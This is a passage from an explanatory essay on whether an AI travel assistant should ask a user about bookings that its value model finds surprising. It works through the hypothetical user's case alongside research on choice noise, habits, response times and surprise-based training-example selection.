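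A surprising train booking raises the odds that the model is missing a value from 1:32 to about 1:4, a factor of 7.6. Over 1,000 trips, the assistant would ask about 127 train bookings and find a missing value behind 24 of them. Asking about 127 randomly chosen trips would uncover about four. Even so, four in five questions about surprising bookings would turn up something else. It is debatable whether 19% counts as "often", the word used in the premise. The premise would be safer if it claimed only that a surprising action is much more likely than an expected one to reveal an error about values.

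(The train's overall chance here is about 13%, against the value model's 5%, so the assistant asks two and a half times as often as its designer would have expected.)

Asking only about more extreme surprises would be of limited help. Even if someone who cared only about price and duration would never take this train, a missing value would explain only 29% of the train bookings, because habits and ear infections produce trips that are just as improbable under the value model. Surprise can distinguish these three causes from ordinary behaviour, but not from each other.

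The result is also sensitive to the 3%. If missing values decided only 1% of trips, with price and duration making up the difference, the figure after a train booking would be 7% instead of 19%. If they decided 10%, it would be 45%. A designer therefore needs some idea of how incomplete the model is before they can learn much from a surprise. The sections "Noise in human choices", "Habitual actions", "Circumstances and beliefs that the model cannot see" and "Values that are missing from the model" cover the evidence on the four rows of the table.

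### When a question is worth its cost

A question can be worth asking even if it usually finds nothing. Let p be the chance that a missing value was behind the action, q the chance that the answer is informative if so, V the benefit of finding the value, and c the cost of asking. Counting only this benefit, the assistant should ask when

$$p\,q\,V > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \frac{V}{c} > \frac{1}{p\,q}$$

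Suppose 60% of answers are informative. After a train booking, asking is worthwhile if the benefit of finding the value is more than 1 / (0.19 × 0.6), or about 9 times the burden of a question. After a flight booking, the benefit has to be about 240 times the burden. If the burden of a question is equivalent to 15 seconds of Ana's time, finding the value must save her a little over two minutes after the train booking and about an hour after the flight booking.

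Two minutes is a low threshold for a value that affects every trip she takes, but an hour is not unreasonably high if she travels often and the assistant will work for her for years. The calculation is therefore a good argument for asking about surprising actions first, but a weaker one for never asking about expected actions.

Asking about everything would find the missing value sooner but take many more questions. If trips are independent, an assistant that asks about every trip needs on average 56 trips, and so 56 questions, to get an informative answer about the missing value. One that asks only about train bookings needs about 69 trips but only nine questions. Once the assistant has found the value, V drops to zero, and further questions are worth asking only if some other benefit justifies them.

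The condition leaves out some benefits and harms of asking. An answer that reveals a slip or an ear infection is also useful. But Ana might name a value that had nothing to do with her choice, and the assistant would then apply it to later trips. A full value-of-information calculation would compare her expected later decisions with and without each possible answer.

### A test on a Dutch energy survey

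Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) ran the closest direct test in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*. They tested whether it helped to first query the people whose choices conflicted with their stated reasons. Their data came from a 2020 survey in which the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted 1,376 people on energy policy. Each participant divided 100 points among six options and could write a motivation for any option they gave points to. In total, 876 participants wrote 3,229 motivations. Four annotators had labelled the values in these texts, and the researchers kept the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

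The researchers wanted to rank the five values for each participant. They began with a table of which values were relevant to which options, counting a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option mentioned it. They then compared several ways of using choices and motivations to produce the rankings.

A hypothetical participant might give 60 points to "inhabitants do it themselves" and 40 to "the market determines what is coming". The participant explains only the 60 points, writing that residents should decide for themselves, a reason that counts as support for self-determination. In the researchers' table, all five values are relevant to the residents' option, but only cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation are relevant to the market option.

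- With choices alone, each value gets the points of every option it is relevant to. Cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation get 100 each, and nature and self-determination get 60. The one value the participant mentioned ties for last place.
- With motivations alone, the method counts mentions. Self-determination comes first with one, and the other four tie at zero.
- A tie-breaking method starts from the choices and uses motivations only to settle ties, so self-determination moves ahead of nature but stays behind the other three.
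- Another method lets motivations overrule choices. The participant did not mention the three values ranked above self-determination, so the method treats them as irrelevant to this person's support for the residents' option. They lose 60 points each and drop to 40, leaving self-determination and nature in the lead with 60.
- A fifth method looks for conflicts between motivations for different options. It has nothing to compare here, because the participant wrote only one.

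The combined method checks for conflicts between motivations, then gives motivations priority over choices, then breaks ties. For this participant, it ranks self-determination first and nature second, with the other three tied.

To judge the rankings, two evaluators familiar with the survey read participants' choices and motivations and decided which of two values mattered more to each person. When both evaluators made the same comparison and agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone. Motivations alone did almost as well as the combined method, so nearly all of the gain came from including motivations.

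That supports asking for reasons, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the figure. The evaluators had read the motivations, which gave an advantage to any method that used them. The evaluators also agreed on only 122 of their 269 shared comparisons, or 45%, so their judgments are an unreliable standard. And the method that used choices alone was easy to beat, because the table marked cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six options, which led the method to rank it first, or joint first, for everybody.

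Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people did judge value profiles that a language model had inferred from their own chats. They compared the model's profile with one from a standard questionnaire, without knowing which was which, and 75% thought the questionnaire's profile represented them better, while 25% preferred the model's. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses Liscio and colleagues' estimates of their 876 participants' value systems to group people around shared ones, but does not examine whom a system should question.

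Liscio and colleagues' second experiment did examine this. The researchers trained a language model to identify the five values in participants' motivations, starting with labelled texts from 10% of the available participants. At each step, they compared two value rankings for each remaining participant, one based only on choices and the other only on motivations, and selected the 39 people whose rankings differed most. They then gave the model the correct labels for those people's motivations and trained it again. They compared this strategy with selecting 39 people at random and with uncertainty sampling, which selects the texts whose labels the model predicts with the least confidence.

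Querying the most inconsistent participants first did no better than either of the other two strategies. All three improved the model quickly and brought it close to its best performance once it had labels for about 30% of the motivations. The value rankings did not differ clearly either. With about 15% of the texts, uncertainty sampling gave slightly worse rankings than the two strategies that selected people, but the difference was small enough to be inconclusive.

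The inconsistency measure tended to pick people who had written little. It compares the value rankings from a participant's choices and motivations, adding two points for each of the ten pairs of values that they put in opposite orders and one for each pair tied in only one ranking. A participant whose motivations mention none of the five values has ten ties, and so scores 10 against a choice ranking without ties. The survey average was 8, so writing nothing relevant scored higher than the average participant's actual disagreements. These participants also gave the language model less text to learn from. Liscio and colleagues add that accurate labels mattered most for the value rankings, so strategies that trained the model about equally well were bound to give similar rankings.

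This result counts less against surprise-triggered asking than it might seem to, because the trigger was different. Surprise compares an action with a prediction made beforehand, and the person gives a reason only afterwards. Liscio and colleagues compared choices with reasons that people had already written. Their method also selected people instead of single actions, and its question was whether the system had read a motivation correctly, which is much narrower than "why did you do that?". The answers came from the annotators' stored labels, not from participants, so the experiment could not show whether people would have corrected the system, changed their minds or ignored the question. The result does show that a plausible measure of conflict can end up selecting for missing data. An assistant could make the same mistake if its model gave poor predictions for routes Ana had rarely travelled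 and it treated every failed prediction as a clue to her values.

A newer experiment on selective questions had a better result. *EgoVeil* (2026) describes a system that learns people's privacy preferences for video from wearable cameras. The system tries to ask about the decisions it would otherwise get wrong, and in this test it could ask about 5% of all decisions. It started with no recorded preferences for each user and worked through four groups of clips in chronological order, making its predictions for each clip before it received feedback. On a fifth group, it predicted privacy decisions better with the preferences it had chosen to ask about than with the same number selected another way. This suggests that well-chosen questions can improve later predictions as well as correct the current one. Here too, though, the experiment used stored annotations instead of live answers from users,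 and confirming a privacy setting is easier than explaining a choice.

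## Noise in human choices

With the base rates used above, price and duration still accounted for 34% of Ana's train bookings, although the train was slower and more expensive than the flight. Those bookings are noise, because no difference in her values, beliefs or circumstances explains them. Noise would prompt more of the assistant's questions than any other single cause. How common noise is in practice depends on what produces it, and people use the word for slips of execution, wavering between near-equal options, and errors in the record.

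### Slips, wavering and faulty records

If Ana's booking was a slip, her honest answer to "why?" is that she didn't mean to book the train. That reveals nothing about her values, but she may still have time to cancel the ticket. "Did you mean to book the train?" is a better question than "why?" for a slip, and she can answer it in one word.

When Ana wavers between options, she still means to choose the one she picks. If two flights leave half an hour apart at the same price, she might take the earlier one this week and the later one next week, and honestly call it a toss-up. A value model that rates the flights about equally gives each a probability of about 50%, so neither choice is surprising. (With a hundred near-equal books, each probability would be low, but the corrections for long lists deal with that.) Wavering can therefore produce a surprising action only when the options are closer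 for Ana than in the model. The model puts the flight 2.94 units of utility ahead of the train. If Ana really hesitated between them, something she cares about must have made up for 30 euros and eight hours. "It was a toss-up" would then be an informative answer, and the assistant should ask what the train had in its favour.

The record may also be wrong. Perhaps Ana flew, but the assistant misread a confirmation email or a colleague booked a train through her account. She can't say why she took the train, because she didn't take it. The assistant should correct the record without changing its model of her.

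### How often people reverse a choice

Experimenters measure noise by asking the same person the same question more than once. Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave people the same 100 choices between pairs of options on two separate occasions to compare theories of how people handle risk. Hey (2001), in *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, tested whether this noise fades with practice. It did for some people, but for others it stayed so high that their underlying preferences were still difficult to identify.

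Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries that paid out on the roll of a four-sided die. Each question came up three times in identical form, with other questions in between, and nobody told the students about the repeats. At least one reversal occurred for 90% of them, but the reversals were very unevenly spread:

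- In three questions, one lottery paid at least as much as the other on every roll. Only 6% of students ever switched on any of these.
- In three more, one lottery was clearly better without winning on every roll, and 3% switched.
- In the four questions with no obvious winner, between 39% and 51% of students switched on each one.

The researchers then asked seven of the questions again, three times in a row, this time telling students about the repeats. Even so, 71% of students gave different answers to the same question. The researchers later asked them why. Of the 52 switchers whom two coders classified the same way, 79% said they had switched on purpose and 12% said they had changed their minds. None said it was a mistake. Most of those who had switched on purpose mentioned hedging or how risky the options were, and one wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each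 a try". When the researchers offered to have a computer flip a coin for a small fee, 29% of students paid at least once.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that much of what looks like noise is a deliberate wish to randomise. Their later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), adds a real-life case in which German university applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, knowing that only one, picked at random, would count. Of these applicants, 14% submitted rankings that disagreed with each other. If they are right, some "noise" is itself a preference, and a model with fixed weights for price and duration can't represent it.

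Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, dispute this reading. They point out that the hard questions, those without an obvious winner, also had the lotteries closest in value. Average payouts differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones, where one lottery was clearly better, so the experiment could not separate a wish to randomise from ordinary errors between near-equal options. In their own experiment, 103 people faced 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, including 30 new pairs that filled this gap. On average, participants were inconsistent on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new pairs and 1.5% of the easy pairs.

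They also tested directly whether people reverse their choices deliberately, in order to mix the two lotteries. After the repeated choices, participants could pick an exact mixture, in the form of an urn with four balls. If people reverse choices in order to mix, someone who wants three of the four balls to be for lottery A should earlier have chosen A three times out of four. Participants picked a mixture in 945 cases, and their earlier choices matched it in only 15% of them.

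That is good evidence that deliberate mixing isn't the usual cause of reversals when the repeats are far apart, as Ana's trips are. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that people sometimes randomise on purpose when an experimenter makes the option obvious. The 79% figure comes from such a situation, but few travellers book the same journey three times in a row.

Both groups agree that reversals are rare when one option is clearly better. The flight beats the train on both price and duration, just as one lottery beat the other on every roll in some of the students' questions. In those questions, only about one choice in a hundred departed from a student's usual answer. If Ana were equally reliable, the model's 5% would be too high. With 1% instead, and the other base rates unchanged, price and duration would account for 9% of her train bookings rather than 34%, and missing values for 26% rather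 than 19%. One weakness of the comparison is that the students had to select a lottery and then press "Submit", which gave them a chance to catch a slip. Ana would have the same chance in a booking app with a confirmation page, but not with one-tap booking.

### When words and choices seem to conflict

Noise can also make people appear to contradict themselves. Economists often measure a preference by asking someone to choose, say, between a certain $14 and a 50% chance of $30, or by asking what certain sum would be worth as much as the gamble. Someone who answers $16 seems to prefer the gamble to the $14. But in many experiments, more people choose the safe option than their valuations suggest. Some researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences, and others that one of the methods is faulty.

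O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that such a gap does not establish either conclusion. Suppose an hour is worth 12 euros to Ana, and a faster flight costs 11 euros more for each hour it saves. She slightly prefers the faster flight, but because the options are close, she books it only 80% of the time. When the assistant asks what an hour is worth to her, she names a figure above 11 euros only 60% of the time. Her booking and her answer will then conflict in 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of cases, even though her values never change.

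O'Donoghue and colleagues' basic model requires only that each person lean the same way when choosing between options as when valuing them. They calculated how far apart the percentages of people favoring an option under the two methods could be if that were true, and compared these limits with 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent papers. In roughly 70 to 80% of the experiments, more people chose the safe option than valuations implied. But even under the strictest assumptions, only 20% of the earlier experiments and 12% of the recent ones fell outside the limits by more than chance would explain.

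A more powerful test gave a different result. It was possible because the recent experiments had collected choices and valuations from the same people, and it assumed that preferences and noise were normally distributed. The test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data, though the rejections could be due to wrong assumptions about noise. The deviations had no consistent direction, with choices more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half.

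One clash between what Ana says and what she books is therefore a poor reason to question her. To detect a real inconsistency, an assistant needs many comparisons from Ana herself and separate estimates of how noisy her bookings and her answers are.

### Training on the most surprising examples

Machine learning researchers have tested a similar rule at large scale. A classifier's loss on an example is usually the surprisal of the correct label. Some training methods save time by concentrating on the examples with the highest loss, since the classifier has little to learn from those it already predicts well.

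Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, tested this with image collections. At each step the method drew a large batch of examples and trained on the tenth of them with the highest loss. The researchers ran some tests with the original labels and others in which they gave each label a 10% chance of being switched at random. They compared the results with training on randomly drawn examples and with a remedy of their own, reducible loss. Final accuracy was as follows:

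| Images | Highest loss | Random | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 90% | 87% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% label noise | 28% | 85% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) | 42% | 54% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% label noise | 4% | 50% | 60% |
| Clothing-1M (labels from the web) | 65% | 70% | 72% |

With clean labels and ten classes, choosing the most surprising examples, those with the highest loss, beat choosing at random. Noise in a tenth of the labels was enough to remove this advantage. In *Prioritized training on points that are learnable*, a workshop version of the work, Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) had already found that the highest-loss examples were overwhelmingly mislabelled. High-loss selection also did worse than random on a hundred classes with clean labels, so noise isn't the only problem. Unusual examples have high loss too, and learning them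 may help little with typical ones.

Reducible loss subtracts the part of the surprise that no training would remove:

$$\text{reducible loss} = -\log_2 P_{\text{now}}(y \mid x) + \log_2 P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the image and y its label. P_now is the probability from the current model, which is still being trained, and P_ref is the probability from a reference model trained on a separate, held-out set of examples. A familiar example has low loss under both models, so the difference is small. The difference is also small for a wrong label, which has high loss under both because the held-out examples do not help to predict it. The difference is large only when the label has high loss under the current model and low loss under the reference model.

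The formula is derived from the aim of picking the example that would most improve predictions on the held-out set. Measuring that improvement directly would require retraining on every candidate. By Bayes' theorem, an example helps to predict the held-out labels exactly as much as those labels help to predict the example, and the second quantity is much easier to estimate. The researchers approximate it further by training the reference model on the held-out examples alone. A reference model with 21 times fewer parameters than the main model worked as well or better.

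Ana's assistant could use this idea by fitting a reference model to a separate set of her trips. Suppose she books the train when the current model gave it a 5% chance and the reference model gave it 40%. The surprisal is 4.32 bits, of which 3 are reducible, so the assistant can learn from the booking. If both models had given the train 5%, the reducible loss would be zero and the assistant would treat the booking as noise.

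That treatment is right for a slip but wrong for a choice based on emissions. Suppose, as before, that Ana takes the train only when the flight uses an old, fuel-hungry aircraft. A reference model limited to price and duration would give those bookings as low a probability as the current model does. Under the workshop paper's definition, a label is noisy if the chosen class of models could not predict it even with unlimited training data, so every action that comes from a missing value counts as noise. The filter would help only if the reference model had features that the value model lacks, such as the type of aircraft.

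Asking about a mistaken choice also does less harm than training on it. A classifier trained on a wrong label learns the error. If the assistant asks about a slip, Ana can correct the record, and only one question is wasted. The accuracy figures are therefore a strong reason not to change a value model automatically after each surprising action, but a weaker reason not to ask about it.

Active learning is closer to asking people for reasons, because the system chooses unlabelled examples and a person labels them. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight active learning methods on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures, across five models and four datasets. The methods generally did no better than picking examples at random, and sometimes did worse.

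Mislabelling was too rare to explain the failure. The methods kept choosing what the researchers call collective outliers, which are groups of examples that resemble each other but differ from the rest. Some questions required reading text in the picture, such as the first word on a black car, and others required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's bonnet stood for. These examples made up 25 to 30% of the data, and the models couldn't learn them. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly such outliers, active learning needed a third to a half as many labels as random selection.

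A correct label for the word on the car does not teach a model to read. Similarly, another train booking does not give a model of price and duration the concept of emissions, though Ana's stated reason might. Removing the outliers made learning more efficient, but doing the same with Ana's bookings would remove the ones that a reason could explain. The way outliers cluster may help distinguish these bookings from slips. Slips should be scattered across her trips, while bookings that reflect the same value missing from the model should have something in common, such as the aircraft. An assistant could look for such a pattern in data outside its value model before deciding that a booking was noise.

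The preference labels that developers use to train language models raise the same problem. A labeller marks the better of two answers, and the developer fits a reward model that predicts the marks, often with the two-option Boltzmann formula. Suppose the reward model gave a 5% chance to each of 100 marks, some of them misclicks and others from labellers who wanted something the majority didn't, such as a shorter answer. A developer who discards all 100 will remove some of the minority's preferences along with the misclicks. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour or neglect minority groups in the data. A reference model given each labeller's identity could separate the cases better, because it could predict a consistent taste for short answers but not a misclick. Showing the same pair to the same labeller again would also help, because a consistent taste is more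 likely to produce the same mark twice than a misclick is.

### Waiting for a second booking

Ana's assistant can use repetition without asking her anything, by waiting for the next similar trip. The earlier base rates applied to single trips. Here we assume that whatever decided one booking also decides the next, because if something new decided every trip, a second train booking would be no evidence about why she made the first. Each explanation's weight is then its base rate multiplied, once for each train booking, by its chance of producing one. After two bookings, the weight is 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0021 for price and duration as modelled, 0.015 each for habit and an unseen circumstance, and 0.03 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.0192 for a missing value. Rescaling these weights gives the second column below.

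| What decided the trips | After one train booking | After two in a row | After three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and duration, as modelled | 34% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Habit | 24% | 29% | 25% |
| Unseen circumstance | 24% | 29% | 25% |
| Missing value | 19% | 37% | 50% |

The second train booking nearly rules out noise as the explanation. Each booking multiplies the odds of a missing value relative to ordinary behaviour by 16 (0.80 / 0.05), but relative to habit by only 1.6 (0.80 / 0.50). Waiting for more bookings would therefore do little to distinguish a missing value from a habit.

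Across 1,000 travellers with these base rates, an assistant that asked after a train booking on the first trip would need 127 questions to reach 24 missing values, as before. If it asked only those who took the train on both of their first two trips, it would need 51 questions to reach 19, which is four-fifths as many missing values with two-fifths of the questions. But because it waited for the second trip, a traveller who booked the first train by mistake would hear nothing while the ticket was still refundable, and someone who travels twice a year would wait months to be asked. A designer could avoid the worst of this by having the assistant ask for confirmation immediately after the first booking and ask "why?" only after the second.

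These figures depend on what persists:

- An ear infection clears up. If the assistant waits until any circumstance behind the first booking has passed, and no new one has arisen, the missing value's share after two bookings rises from 37% to 51%.
- Some people are steadily noisy, as Hey found. If price and duration would lead Ana to take the train 20% of the time instead of 5%, they still account for 41% of cases after two bookings, and a missing value for only 23%.
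- A fault in the records can repeat. If the assistant misreads every confirmation from one airline as a train ticket, waiting will make the error look more and more like a value.

### How long the choice took

The assistant can also record how long Ana took to choose, which requires no effort from her. People generally take longer when options are close. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, the median time for a first answer was 10 seconds when neither lottery was the obvious winner and 4 or 5 seconds otherwise. *An Economist and a Psychologist Form a Line* reports an experiment in which people choosing between lines of different lengths took longer over suboptimal choices than over optimal ones.

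*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) uses this regularity to give conditions under which response times show that a person really prefers one option to another, a result described in EU Research's *Bringing noise into economic models*. Roughly, the argument assumes that on each occasion the person feels a difference in value between the options, equal to the true difference plus noise, and chooses faster when the felt difference is larger. Suppose that within every possible time limit, the person chooses the train at least as often as the flight. Then strong feelings for the train were at least as common as equally strong feelings for the flight, so the average felt difference cannot favour the flight, whatever the distribution of the noise.

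Suppose Ana takes the train on 12 of 20 similar trips and flies on the other eight. The count suggests that she prefers the train. But if she chose six of the eight flights within ten seconds and only two of the twelve trains that quickly, her response times don't support that conclusion. She may strongly prefer flying, with noise outweighing that preference slightly more than half the time. If she had instead taken her time over the flights and chosen most of the trains quickly, her response times would support the count.

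The theorem needs many choices of the same kind, but surprise-triggered asking starts from one, so the assistant can only compare how long Ana took over a booking with her usual time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues warn that people speed up as they get used to a screen, and that part of any response time is spent reading and tapping. A phone call would also look like hesitation. With those allowances, a slow train booking suggests that Ana found the options closer than the model did. A fast one makes wavering unlikely, but it could equally be a slip, a firm decision to cut her emissions, or habit, since she opens the rail website every week.

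## Habitual actions

If Ana booked the train because she opened the rail website as she does every week, she didn't tap the wrong row, but she didn't weigh the train against the flight either. Her booking was a habit, an action that a familiar cue triggers regardless of how much the person now wants its outcome. Doing something often doesn't make it a habit in this sense. Someone who drinks coffee every morning, but would stop as soon as they no longer enjoyed it, has a steady preference for coffee.

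### The devaluation test

To tell the two apart, psychologists make the outcome worthless and see whether the action continues. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the original version, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters put the rat off the pellets, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea.
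3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

The lever delivered no pellets in the last step, so the rat could not learn afresh that pressing it brought something unpleasant. It would press less only if it remembered what the lever used to bring and no longer wanted it. Rats with moderate training did press less, but rats with extensive training kept pressing. *Habits in Dual Process Models* (Wood, Labrecque and colleagues, 2014) gives the human example of people who are used to eating popcorn at the cinema and eat it even when it is stale.

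### Stored values and plans

In reinforcement learning terms, *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes habits as model-free control, in which a person stores a value for each action based on the rewards that followed it in the past. It describes planned actions as model-based control, in which the person works out each action's value from what they currently believe it will lead to. The model here is the person's own picture of the world, not the assistant's value model.

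Suppose Ana's weekly train journey is worth 10 to her and the coach would be worth 6. Engineering works then put buses on half the line, which cuts the value of the train journey to 2, and Ana reads about this beforehand. Under model-based control, she replaces the 10 with a 2 and books the coach. Under model-free control, the news changes nothing, because the stored value Q moves only when she experiences a reward r:

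$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

With a learning rate α of 0.2, the first bad journey lowers the stored value to 10 + 0.2 × (2 − 10) = 8.4. The next three lower it to 7.1, 6.1 and 5.3, so Ana takes four bad journeys before the coach has the higher value. The devaluation test applies before the first of these journeys, when she knows about the buses but hasn't yet sat on one. A value model that assumes she plans her trips would count all four bookings as evidence that she doesn't mind the buses.

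*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning is not really a model of habit, because rewards drive it throughout. Four bad journeys were enough to change Ana's behaviour, but a direct link between cue and action, built up by repetition, could persist despite them.

### Whether people show habits in the laboratory

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation, as it does with rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys for two snacks, either on one day or over three days, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who trained for three days kept pressing for that snack.

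De Wit and colleagues then failed five times to show an effect of training, including in two attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment. In another attempt, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had six practice trials and others had 99 before the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. The extra practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal that no longer did anything. Two more teams repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of training either. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried the other standard test, in which pressing starts to prevent the reward, and reported the result in their title, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

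In both repeats of the snack experiment, most participants kept pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack even after a single day of training, and the two teams concluded that the task produces habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suggest instead that many participants still wanted the snack. Participants received their winnings at the end and did not have to eat anything, so someone who was full could sensibly keep collecting food for later.

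To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars worth money, and later announced that any further gold would cost participants money. Of 107 students, 66% clearly cut back on pressing for gold, and most of the others cut back somewhat. Students who trained six times as much as the others were no more likely to keep pressing. Students who cut back least also tended to rate the gold as less unpleasant. In the two earlier teams' data, people whose liking for the snack fell less also cut back less, although the correlations were weak (0.20 and 0.28).

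If this explanation is right, the earlier experimenters made the same mistake as an assistant that knows only price and duration. They left out the goal of eating the snack later, so actions that served it looked like habits.

The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment outside the laboratory. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, gave 133 people a phone game in which they could search for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Some players on the third day, and others on the tenth, got a message that the warehouse was full, so any more gold that day would be worthless. Each search also had a small cost. Searches fell by about 88% after the short training and by 72 to 77% after the long training, according to a statistical model's estimates.

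Longer training made people less responsive, but even the long-trained players gave up about three-quarters of their searches. The researchers' preplanned score of each player's adjustment showed no difference between short and long training. Players who relied more on model-free learning in a separate task adjusted better in the game, the opposite of what the equation above would suggest.

Habits may show up more clearly when people have little time to think. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, had 57 people practise responses to pictures for six days. One group then had to switch to a different response for some of the pictures. They gave the old response about 19 percentage points more often when they had less than half a second to prepare than when they had slightly longer. The other group had to hold back responses whose outcome had lost its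 value, and time pressure affected them much less. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports that extra practice biased responses made within about a second, but that the effect had largely gone after three seconds.

The evidence that practised responses happen before deliberate ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that people persist with something they no longer want. Habit could easily make Ana open the rail website, which takes a second. It is less likely to make her book a journey that takes eight hours longer than the flight when she has to choose a date, a seat and a fare, unless the app lets her book with one tap.

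### How much of daily life is habitual

Studies of everyday life give much higher figures for habit than these experiments might suggest, but they define it differently. In *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002), students wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling each time their watch chimed, once an hour. An action counted as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of actions when 70 students recorded one action per chime for a day, and 43% when 209 students recorded everything they were doing at each chime over two days. In the larger study, the figure ranged from 88% for washing and dressing to 21% for cleaning, with travel at 58%. *A new look at habits and the interface between habits and goals* (Wood and Neal, 2007) put the overall figure at about 45% for students and other adults.

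Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, prompted 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week. Participants rated whether habit had started what they were doing and, separately, whether it was helping them carry it out. By their ratings, habit started 65% of actions and helped to carry out 88%. For Ana, opening the rail website would be starting the action, and tapping through its pages would be carrying it out. Only the start bears on why she took the train, because people can carry out a deliberate decision habitually.

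Neither study used a devaluation test. Habits form when people repeat an action in the same place, but people also repeat actions because they want the same outcome every day. Wood and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of automatic behaviour, since students were thinking about something else during 51 to 60% of habitual actions and only 29 to 36% of others. But people can also daydream while doing something they want to do.

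The percentages also describe moments in a day, many of which people spend washing, eating or watching television. They don't measure how often habit decides a long-distance trip, which the earlier calculation put at 6%.

### Habits that the model takes for values

The more regular a habit is, the less it surprises a model fitted to behaviour. Suppose Ana takes the train on 49 of 50 weekly trips out of habit, although a coach on the same route is now as fast and 4 euros cheaper. The designer has added a term to the value model for how much she likes the train on this route. To give the train a 98% probability, the term must be ln 49 plus 0.04 for the extra cost, or 3.93. At the earlier weight of 0.01 per euro, the model now implies that she would pay up to 393 euros more per trip to avoid the coach.

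Each further train booking has a surprisal of only 0.03 bits, so the assistant never asks about it. If the assistant also books her trips, it will keep buying train tickets. If it learns from those purchases, it will treat its own bookings as evidence of what she wants.

A habit can surprise the model when a cue sets it off in the wrong place. *Habits in Dual Process Models* explains that similar cues can trigger the same habit, so someone who adds sugar to coffee in their own cup will add it in other cups too. Planning any trip might then send Ana to the rail website, even one where the model gave the flight a 95% chance. Or she may have booked this train out of habit, having taken it for years before the assistant's records began. In either case, "Did you look at flights?" is a better question than "why?", because she may want to change the ticket once she has looked.

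Ana also surprises the model when she breaks a habit. If she has flown to see her sister every December for ten years and takes the train this year, her old routine can't explain the change. Asaf Mazar, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, told Forbes that people often fall back on habits unless they strongly want to act differently. People also tend to think more before non-habitual actions, according to ratings by students in a study by Wood and colleagues. Ana may therefore have thought more about booking the train than she did about booking her usual flights.

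Habits depend on cues, so a routine may also end for a mundane reason, such as the airline closing its app or her sister moving nearer a station. Removing habit from the earlier table of explanations for a surprising train booking raises the chance that a missing value was responsible from 19% to 25%. A broken routine is therefore a somewhat better occasion for a question than the average surprise.

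The first break from a ten-year routine has high surprisal, even if its Bayesian surprise is low. But an assistant that treats the break as a mistake and offers to rebook Ana's usual flight would push her back towards a routine she may have decided to give up.

### Whether habits show what people value

One view is that a habit is mere conditioning and reveals nothing about a person's values. The rats that kept pressing for food they no longer wanted fit this description. Wood and colleagues point out that people can also pick up habits unintentionally, as by-products of doing something else. The students they studied rated habitual actions as less important to their goals and less informative about who they were than other actions. They also reported pride in 13% of habitual actions, compared with 23% of others.

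These ratings are weak evidence against a link between habits and values, though. Few people take pride in brushing their teeth or think it says much about them, but most want healthy teeth.

The opposing view is that habits are left over from earlier goals. Wood and Neal argue that goals lead people to repeat actions until they become habits, so an observer can infer goals from habits. Once formed, however, a habit changes slowly and does not shift much when the goals do. On this account, Ana's weekly train booking is evidence of what she wanted when she began taking the train. She may have chosen it because the coach was then an hour slower. The more her circumstances have changed since, the less weight the assistant should give the booking.

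People may also endorse their habits now. In Rebar and colleagues' study, 76% of actions matched what the person intended, so habit could have started at most 24% of actions against or without an intention. Some of the matches may have occurred because people inferred their intentions from what they usually do. Still, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) reanalysed data on action slips and found that habitual responses arise whatever the person's goals are, but can operate alongside them.

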